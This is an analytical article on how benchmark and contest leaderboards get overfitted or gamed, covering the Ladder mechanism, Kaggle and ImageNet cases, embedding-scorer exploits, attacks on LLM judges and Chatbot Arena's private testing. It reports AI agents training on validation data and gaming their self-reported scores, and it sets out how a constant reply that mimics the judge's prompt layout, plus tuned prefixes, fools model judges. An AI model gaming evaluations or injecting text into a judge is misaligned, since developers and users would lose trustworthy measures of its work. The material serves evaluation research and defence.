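2. When the team submits an entry, the host calculates its loss on the public test set.
3. If the loss is lower than the recorded best by more than η, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, records it as the new best and announces it.
4. Otherwise, the host announces the old best again.

With a margin of 0.01 and a recorded best loss of 0.30, an entry with a loss of 0.295 gets the reply 0.30, the same as a terrible entry would. An entry with a loss of 0.283 gets 0.28. The team can no longer tell which random lists scored 51% and which scored 49%, which the random-guess attack depends on. Even with no margin, a series of 400 random lists sets fewer than seven new records on average, so the attacker has about seven useful votes instead of 400.

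The guarantee concerns the gap between the announced best and the lowest true loss among the team's entries so far, where "true" means on the whole population from which the host drew the test set. With a suitable margin, the gap is very likely to stay below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

however cleverly the team chooses its *k* submissions. When the host announces every score, the gap can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The proof works by counting. Losses lie between 0 and 1 and each announcement lowers the record by about η, so there can be only about 1/η announcements. That limits the number of different histories of feedback a team could see, and therefore the number of different entries it could end up submitting. With so few possible entries, a large test set is unlikely to flatter any of them much.

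The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that the loss has fixed limits. If the host keeps a separate record for each team, it also assumes that each team has only one account. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that doesn't need the one-account assumption, in which the host keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard.

The proven bound is also loose for contests of ordinary size. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the best margin guarantees an error of at most about 21 percentage points (with 95% confidence), which is worse than the 10-point lead from the attack. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulations, where its error stayed within what chance alone would produce. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the bound with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).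 But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

Hosts may also find it hard to choose the margin before a contest starts. Blum and Hardt propose a version that automatically sets it to the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. They used this version to replay 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. On the private leaderboard, the only change in the top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. On the public one, fifth, sixth and seventh changed order. None of these changes was statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that it would have improved this one.

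Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four others developed the reusable holdout in the same period, applying a related idea to data analysis in general. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) introduces the problem with an analyst who wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of variables about people's diets. If she selects the variables that look promising and then tests them on the same data, she will find effects that don't exist. A holdout (data set aside for checking) prevents this once, but after she revises her model in response to the check, the holdout is no longer independent of the model. With the reusable holdout, she instead sends each question to a program that controls access to the holdout. If the training data and the holdout roughly agree, the program returns the figure from the training data. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added.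 She can then check many ideas without collecting new data each time.

### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge, then the main test of image recognition, allowed each group two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a research team at the Chinese search company Baidu got round this limit by using at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period in March.

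The organisers noticed on 14 May. Five days later they published ImageNet's first notice, which didn't name the company. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised in a message to the community for what he called a mistake. He later told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed him. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reports that the company had at first spoken of an "honest mistake" but now said it had "zero tolerance" for rule-breaking.

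The organisers thought the extra submissions could have given "a small but potentially significant advantage". A rough calculation also suggests the advantage was small. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so a system that gets 5% of them wrong has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good systems would therefore look about 0.2 points better than it was if their errors were independent, and less if the systems were nearly identical. But the leading systems were close enough by then for a fraction of a point to matter, and publishing a record brings a research team publicity. The team also learned from the extra scores which ideas to pursue, a benefit that is harder to estimate.

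A Ladder with a separate record for each account would not have solved the problem, since 30 accounts would have had 30 records. ImageNet also had no private test set, scored once at the end, to correct the results the team had already published.

### What 120 Kaggle contests show

If the theory described ordinary participants, overfitting would be common in popular contests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for it in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy, 40 by AUC and 46 by one of three other metrics. Kaggle normally splits the test questions at random into a public and a private set, so if participants had overfitted to the leaderboard, their public scores should be systematically better than their private ones.

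Public scores were mostly not inflated by overfitting. Among the contests scored on accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247), on predicting voting outcomes, had almost identical public and private scores. Across these contests, the average difference was usually within 2 points in either direction and centred on zero, as would be expected by chance. Roelofs and colleagues then looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, since these had probably adapted most to the leaderboard. In this group, public accuracy was about 1 point higher than private accuracy in a contest run for the insurer Allstate, and about 1 point lower in one on speech recognition.

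Five of the accuracy contests had larger gaps, and each had an obvious flaw. One, on robots detecting surfaces, did not split its data randomly. Another used about 4,000 test cases, all brain recordings from only seven people. A third had 90 questions in its public test set, and the last two had 209 and 100 in their private ones. Most contests with large gaps were classroom exercises, not Kaggle's featured prize contests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

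In a stricter check, they took each submission's total number of mistakes and calculated how often randomly re-dividing the questions between the public and private sets would produce a score gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But with hundreds of thousands of test questions, this check detects differences far too small to matter to a user. Bönisch and Losaria's newer analysis of Kaggle's data also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

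Small differences in score can still change who wins. If a thousand teams are within half a point of each other, a quarter-point of luck can move a team hundreds of places. Roelofs and colleagues measured scores rather than ranks because ranks can change a great deal without any overfitting. They studied only classification contests, so their findings may not carry over to forecasting contests such as M5.

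The study ends by questioning whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. Its evidence can't settle this, because Kaggle restricted submissions and awarded prizes based on a private test set in the contests it examined. A Kaggle participant who inflates her public score with a majority vote of random guesses wins no money by doing so. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* mentions two other motives for attacking a leaderboard, which are to discourage rivals from making a final submission and to extract the public labels as extra training data. But most participants had little reason to attack the leaderboard, so the study is better evidence about accidental overfitting than about what people do when the public score determines who gets paid.

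### Why participants overfit so little

Benjamin Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that the field had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) note in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that differences between the old and new images explain most of the fall.

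Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason for such results. Researchers who ignore small changes in score and build only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several other reasons. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred submissions amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tries. Researchers may also adapt in limited ways, such as starting from their most recent attempt, whereas the worst-case theory allows any strategy.

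Scores also reveal less when each question has many possible answers, because random guesses are almost always wrong. The ARC Prize's organisers gave out 10,000 scores on 100 private puzzles, which would be more than enough to recover every answer if the answers were yes or no. But each answer is a grid of coloured squares, so a participant who submitted random grids would score zero almost every time and learn almost nothing.

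Bertran and colleagues favour another explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A winning recipe might consist of a standard architecture, a standard training method and a few settings, which is too short a description to contain many accidental details of a test set. To check this, they had an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. The agent saw only its score on a validation set (data for comparing models during development). A second copy of Claude then received the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). In 38 of 41 cases, the second copy came within 5% of the original performance or beat it. Throughout, the first agent's validation scores stayed close to its results on data it had never been scored on.

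In a test of an extreme version of the Ladder, the agent learned only whether each model was better than its best so far. With this single bit of feedback, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. If this result holds more widely, it greatly weakens one of the main objections to the Ladder, that honest participants need detailed feedback.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. They often trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. When a fresh agent tried to reproduce the results from a short description, it failed for all 38 of these checkpoints and for 6 of the other 64, so an organiser could use the same procedure to screen suspicious entries.

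*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle contests for AI agents. In these experiments, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and partly to their using the same validation data both to improve models and to choose among them. The figure probably overstates these problems, because an entry chosen for its test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

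### Evidence from language model benchmarks

Language model developers often select models on the same data they use to report results. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the teams behind the influential language models BERT and RoBERTa did this with part of GLUE, a suite of language tasks. To measure the effect, Fregonara's team trained 36,000 models on three GLUE tasks and two image benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data.

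Choosing on the test set inflated the results on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. On MRPC, a GLUE task about recognising paraphrases, they gave the same accuracy in only 13%. The models stayed in almost the same order if everybody chose on the test set. But a paid leaderboard creates a situation where only one developer does so and gains an advantage over the others. Thirty combinations per model is also a small search compared with what a large company could afford.

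Some newer benchmarks publish half of their questions and keep the rest private, so that the organisers can compare scores on the two halves. *NitiBench+* (2026), which covers Thai law, reports that 13 models had nearly the same scores and ranks on its released and hidden questions. Its organisers treat a much better score on the released half as a sign that a model has trained on it. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, most models did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones. The differences ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, with averages of 8.4 for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of memorisation. That caution is sensible, because scores on 500 tasks can vary considerably by chance and the public half may be easier. The gaps also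 don't show whether a model has seen the published answers or its developers have adapted it to returned scores.

A direct attack gives clearer evidence of what scores can reveal. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapted the random-guess attack to language models. Random answers to open questions would be useless, so they used random rules to choose which of two real models would answer each question. This made every question a choice between two options again, so having many possible answers no longer protected the benchmark. They submitted thousands of these combinations and built a final entry by majority vote.

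They tested two restricted kinds of feedback on saved results from four benchmarks. Under the first, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. Under the second, the attacker saw an entry's score on every task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final entry that comes first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking:

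| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61% | 100% |

In 250 trials per benchmark, none of the final entries ranked first on the held-back questions. In these tests, the rule of announcing only new records counted any improvement as a record, however small, and it often failed even for a single overall score. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the false winners to 8% with overall scores, but only to 67% with task scores.

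The advantage of tracking only the best results can disappear when a benchmark has many tasks, because there are many ways to be best. An entry that is mediocre overall may set a record in mathematics, or in some weighted mixture of mathematics and translation, and each record gives the attacker new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log *k* for *k* submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the test set must grow in proportion to √k, and the advantage is gone.

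The attack needs far more submissions than most leaderboards would accept from one participant, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a company that can score its own models on a published benchmark has no submission limit and could try 32,768 combinations.

### When reusing a test set is safe

Reusing a test set is mostly harmless under the conditions Roelofs and colleagues studied, if the sponsor only wants to know roughly how good a model is. The test set was large, the host drew the public and private questions from the same source, and participants submitted models they hoped would work. An error of half a point would rarely change whether a sponsor uses a model, but it could easily decide who receives a prize, so the private test set matters more in a contest than in research.

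A large test set protects well against accidental overfitting but not against a deliberate attack. At the suggested minimum of 10,000 examples, 400 random submissions still produce a lead of 6 points on yes-or-no questions. Log-loss is more dangerous, because a few dozen precise scores can reveal hundreds of labels. A host that uses it should score the public leaderboard on cases that don't count toward the final result, or give feedback in a different metric. A breakdown of scores by task is useful to buyers, but the host could wait until after the deadline to publish it.

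The risk is greatest on leaderboards where the public score is the reward, as it was for Baidu. Participants keep whatever they gain by probing or by selecting lucky results, because the host doesn't rescore entries on a private test set. Submission limits therefore matter a great deal, but they work only if the host can tell who is behind each account.

AI agents make it easier to submit repeatedly. Bertran and colleagues' agents did not overfit when they saw only scores, but in those runs they were instructed to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. In the runs where agents were instructed to win at all costs, they also saw the validation examples. The experiments therefore don't show what an agent would do if it saw only scores and its owner was paid for the highest one. The random-guess attack takes only a few lines of code, and an agent could find it described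 in published papers.

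## Contests scored by a model: nonsense text that wins points

Accuracy and log-loss can score labels but not written answers, because the same correct answer can be worded in different ways. Some hosts therefore score written answers with a neural network, which either measures how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer or grades it directly. Participants can then look for text that the network scores incorrectly. If the network is public, they can search for such text on their own computers, where no submission limit applies.

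### Guessing a hidden prompt

In early 2024 Kaggle ran LLM Prompt Recovery, a contest with $200,000 in prizes and more than 2,000 teams, according to an excerpt from the second edition of *The Kaggle Book* published by Packt. Each test case paired a text with a version rewritten by Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Participants had to guess the prompt, the instruction Gemma had followed, such as "Convert this into a sea shanty". Slides by the competitor payanotty (2024), *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, show that the host supplied only one example with its prompt.

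The evaluator was sentence-t5-base, a public model that turns a sentence into an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and training gives sentences with similar meanings similar coordinates. Kaggle compared the embedding of each guess, *u*, with that of the true prompt, *v*, by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Kaggle cubed this result to mark down poor guesses, so a similarity of 0.9 scored 0.73 and one of 0.7 scored 0.34. A team's score was the average over the test set.

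Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, lists the scores of several guesses when the true prompt is "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.97 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.90 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.64 |
| Make this text better. | 0.62 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.59 |

A participant who works out that Gemma wrote a song gets barely more than one who answers "Make this text better" without reading anything.

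### Why vague answers scored well

Suppose a participant gives the same answer to every test case, and all embeddings have length 1. The answer's average similarity to the true prompts is the dot product of its embedding and the mean of their embeddings, so the best fixed answer points in the direction of that mean. If two random true prompts have an average similarity of *s*, the mean has a length of about √s, which is also the best fixed answer's average similarity. When *s* is 0.7, a guess that matches a different test case's prompt earns about 0.7³, or 0.34, while the best fixed answer earns about 0.84³, or 0.59.

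The real contest was similar. One competitor's working notes, *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), record that "Improve the text to this" scored 0.60 on the public leaderboard, while many entries that used Mixtral, a large language model, scored lower. The same competitor's *Solution Summary* reports 0.63 for a longer sentence about improving the text and altering its tone.

The central answer did not have to be English. Yüksel, who came 11th, found that even a simple automated search produced strings of word fragments that scored higher on average than any natural prompt. *Prompt Recovery Challenge* focuses on a faster search and reports submitting the same machine-made string for every test case. That entry ignored both texts and came 13th of 2,175 teams.

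The third-place team did read the texts, but gained little from doing so. Its fixed template, which Packt's excerpt calls nonsensical to a human reader, scored 0.70 alone. A language model the team trained to guess the prompts scored about 0.62 alone. The full system scored just above 0.71. It combined the template with the guesses, a second model that suggested keywords, a third that rejected implausible guesses, and separate templates for different kinds of prompt.

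### What "lucrarea" did

The third-place template contained the word "lucrarea" (Romanian for "the work") many times, though it has nothing to do with the contest's prompts. According to *LLM Prompt Recoveryコンペの振り返り* (ktm, 2024), the teams that finished first to fifth and tenth all added the word to their answers.

The word "lucrarea" was a substitute for the special token that the T5 model uses to mark the end of each sentence. Participants who ran the scorer at home found that adding extra copies of this token raised the similarity. Kaggle's leaderboard used a different software version of the same model, which broke a typed token into ordinary characters. According to payanotty, the winner therefore searched exhaustively for ordinary text whose embedding was close to the token's, and the results included "lucrarea". ktm gives a slightly different explanation, that the word is close to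 the broken-up characters, and says the reason is unknown.

The winner, quoted in the Packt excerpt, says the marker pulls a sentence towards "some focal point in the embedding space, maybe the center of it". This fits payanotty's description of the scorer, which averages the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, so each added token shifts the average. The shift helps a guess that is far from the true prompt, but the winner warned that it can hurt one that is already close. Adding the string raised scores overall because most guesses were poor.

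The winner's write-up, as payanotty quotes it, puts the gain at "up to +0.05". *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* describes a team in the top 3.4%, or roughly 74th place, that scored 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the winner. A team could therefore have made up most of the distance between 74th and first place with a string that carried no information about any prompt.

### Why the private test set didn't help

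Kaggle ranked teams on private test cases, as usual, but this offered almost no protection, because the nonsense strings exploited the scorer and the same scorer was used on both halves of the data. The team that submitted the same answer for every test case lost about half a percentage point on the private half and dropped from 12th to 13th.

Yüksel suggests adding a classifier that checks whether an answer is valid English. It would have blocked "lucrarea", at least until someone found a string that passed the classifier too. It would not have blocked "Make this text better", which is valid English. *Solution Summary* objects to scoring by similarity at all, because different prompts can lead to the same rewrite. It proposes perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. A guess would then score well if it made the rewritten text likely. That is closer to what the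 host wanted to know, but a participant could paste the rewritten text into the guess and ask the model to repeat it.

A host could also keep a second embedding model secret and use it for the final ranking. This would probably defeat tricks that depend on how one version of one model handles punctuation, but it would do less against vague answers. Yüksel suspects that larger embedding models would make the attack harder but not impossible, because they too would have a middle ground between all the likely answers.

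### A constant reply that beat real models

A chatbot can act as a judge without a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 instructions, uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as its judge. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's reply with a baseline model's reply and picks the better one. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Such benchmarks are popular because they are cheap and their rankings agree closely with those from human votes, which can take weeks to collect.

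Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how far a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, could mislead the judge. They first had ChatGPT write replies containing self-praise or a request for a high mark. These won less than 1% of comparisons.

They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. The judge receives a single text containing the question, the two replies and a request to choose. The null model's reply contained a fake question and two empty fake replies, placed so that the judge would treat them as the real ones. This judge tended to choose the first of two identical replies, so the researchers arranged the labels to make the first count as theirs. The trick worked whichever position the benchmark gave the null model.

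Finally, they ran an automated search for a prefix that made the reply more effective. They assumed a cheater would not know the benchmark's questions, so they tuned the prefix on a different, public set of questions.

| Benchmark | Constant reply | Constant reply with prefix | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
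| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment was meant to stop models from winning with long replies, but it raised the constant reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because that reply was short.

Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to keep the judge's instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. With a smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, a reply tuned on paraphrased instructions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real ones. The second was a filter for text with unusually high perplexity. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity found among GPT-4's normal replies, and the handwritten version of the attack passed.

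These were demonstrations, and anyone reading the constant reply would have seen at once that it was not an answer. Zheng and colleagues also added the attack to the replies of a working model, GPT-3.5, which started from a higher win rate and rose above 90%. A company doing this could gain publicity from a high rank but would risk a scandal if anyone read the outputs.

### Judges with an answer key

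Later work found the same kind of weakness in judges other than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now long out of date. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied judges that are given a reference answer and only need to decide whether a reply matches it. Developers use such judges to train models on reasoning problems, so the participant is the model in training, and the reward takes the place of payment. Superficial replies with no reasoning still led the judges to report a match. Neither using a larger judge nor asking the judge to reason step by step reliably helped, and mid-sized judges sometimes balanced accuracy and robustness better than larger ones.

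Removing the question from the judge's input significantly reduced the number of false matches, presumably because the judge then had little to do but compare two answers. Training the judge on a set of 180,000 examples, extended to include empty replies of this sort, also reduced the problem substantially. These results are good evidence that a host can fix a known weakness, but weaker evidence about patterns that were not in the training set, which paid participants will look for.

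Detecting attacks has gone less well. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that makes a judge choose a particular reply. Three detection methods, two of them based on perplexity, missed between 40% and 100% of the manipulated inputs. The survey also describes an attack on models that screen replies for harmful content. Emojis inserted into a reply change how the judge splits words into tokens. Like "lucrarea", this attack exploits a step that comes before the network processes any meaning.

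### When a panel of judges helps

If one judge can be misled, a host might average the marks of several. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with a standard deviation of σ, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With five judges whose errors are unrelated, the panel's error is 0.45σ, less than half that of a single judge. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.92σ, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.89σ. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

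Model judges often share biases. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, tested whether 14 models could tell valid feedback from invalid. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. A majority vote can make this worse. If three judges each catch 25% of invalid answers, and their mistakes are independent, a majority catches only 16% of them. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, the panel catches 58%, but it also wrongly rejects about 12% of valid answers when each judge accepts 96% of them.

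A panel of judges helps against a deliberate attack only if the same text does not mislead them all. Zheng and colleagues' handwritten reply won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. They suggest that the Llama models were worse at following instructions, including the fake ones in the reply. A majority vote of these three judges would have rejected the reply nearly every time. But when the researchers tuned a prefix against either Llama model, the win rate with that model rose to about 95%. A panel therefore protects well against a participant who has studied one judge, but less well against a participant who can query every judge and search for text that works on each.

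*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) describes a Kaggle contest, "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", in which participants had to write inputs that would make model judges disagree. Misleading a judge was the assigned task, so it was not gaming. An entry succeeds only if it changes some judges' scores and not others', so participants look for errors that the judges don't share. Someone trying to cheat a panel needs a text that raises every judge's score, and a high score for disagreement is no evidence of how hard such a text is to find.

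The median of several judges' marks is harder to game than the average. If five judges would each normally give an answer 2 out of 10, and a participant misleads one into giving it 10, the average rises to 3.6 while the median stays at 2. The participant would have to mislead three judges to move the median to 10. Hosts can also look for weaknesses before the contest opens by entering a blank reply, a fixed vague sentence and a request for full marks. In the prompt contest, the vague sentence would have scored about 0.60, high enough to alert the host to the weakness.

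## Chatbot Arena: private variants and manipulated votes

Chatbot Arena collects human votes, for which automatic judges are a cheap substitute. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The questions come from the public and have no official answers, so there is no answer key to steal. But developers can still choose which models to enter, and anybody can vote.

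### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from paired contests. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of their battles. Two models with equal ratings should each win half. The site calculates ratings from the votes by choosing the set that makes the observed results most probable.

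The rating differences at the top are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. By the formula, that equals a gap of 56 points, so neighbouring models in the top 20 were about 3 points apart on average. A gap that small determines which company can announce that it is first, though few users would notice it.

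That announcement is worth money even though the site pays no prize. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as a credible sign of quality. The companies compete for the top rank. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st.

### Twenty-seven private versions

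The best-known criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which covers two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They had noticed that one of these models seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked the operators about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several unreleased versions of a model.

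To find out how common this was, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it, a method that can misattribute models. The team found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image understanding.

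After seeing the results, a developer could release the variant it liked best and withdraw the others, whose scores stayed secret. Singh and colleagues call this selective disclosure. It resembles choosing the best of many submissions on a reused test set, but the public doesn't know how many variants the developer tested.

### How much luck 27 tries can buy

Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their measured ratings would differ, because different voters judge each variant on different questions. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The developer publishes that variant, so the published rating is too high even though nobody has falsified a vote.

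The size of a standard error depends on the number of votes. Against equal opponents, a model's share of wins over *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5 / √n, and near 50% each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is therefore about 6.3 points. The table shows the average gain from luck alone:

| Equally good variants | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
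|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 13-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to only 51.9%, but it moves the model up about four places in a top 20 where gaps average 3 points.

The gain fades if the released model keeps collecting votes. If the site pools 3,000 lucky private votes with 3,000 fresh ones, the 13-point gain shrinks to about 6 points, and after 27,000 fresh votes little more than 1 point remains. The operators are right that the bias disappears in the long run, but a developer gets most of its publicity in the first few days after launch, when the rating still depends mostly on the votes it used to choose the model.

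The gain is harder to interpret because real variants differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 6.3²), or 16.3 points, and the best of 27 will look about 33 points better than the average variant. On average, 28 of those points are a real difference and 5 are luck. The developer has found a model that voters like better, which is a legitimate use of a test. Its rivals may still object if they had no chance to do the same.

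The two sides were mostly addressing different questions. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 of them, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena's own simulation used identical models and gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that helping a developer choose its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than 3,000 votes would produce by chance, so most of the gain would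 have to come from real differences between the variants.

Singh and colleagues also tried selective testing on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 between identical models is unremarkable. But a developer with many variants can benefit from this kind of noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, a gap large enough that some of it probably reflected a real difference.

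### Who was allowed to test privately

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena denies both claims. It points to rules for unreleased models that it published in March 2024, and says any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also says that Cohere had run nine private tests since January 2025, including tests of image models, and that this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

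The reply does not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. It promises that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old version was unclear on this. The rule does little for small laboratories that don't know about it. Cohere's researchers learned of it only by asking, and had not tested any private variants before they began their experiments.

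### User data and removed models

Private testing also gives a developer the questions that users type. A company that serves its model through its own connection to the site can record every question sent to that model. When Cohere's team went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the battle data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's two figures for open models total 38.6%, so the disagreement is mainly about which models to call open.

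Some of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while one from Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

To measure how much arena data might help a model, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 0%, 30% and 70% of their examples taken from the arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the copies' win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the training had improved their answers to arena questions but not their general knowledge. Of the questions users asked in the arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the following month.

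The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena points out that an automatic judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the number, but by the rating formula, the same improvement among human voters would be worth about 200 points. If even a tenth of that carried over to the live leaderboard, access to data would matter more than the luck of testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

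The audit also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of commercial ones. Removing a model can distort the ratings of the others if users' questions change afterwards. In one simulation, four models played 2,000 battles while the questions shifted from one kind of task to another. When the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed, because that model's rating reflected only the older questions and the others were still measured against it. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

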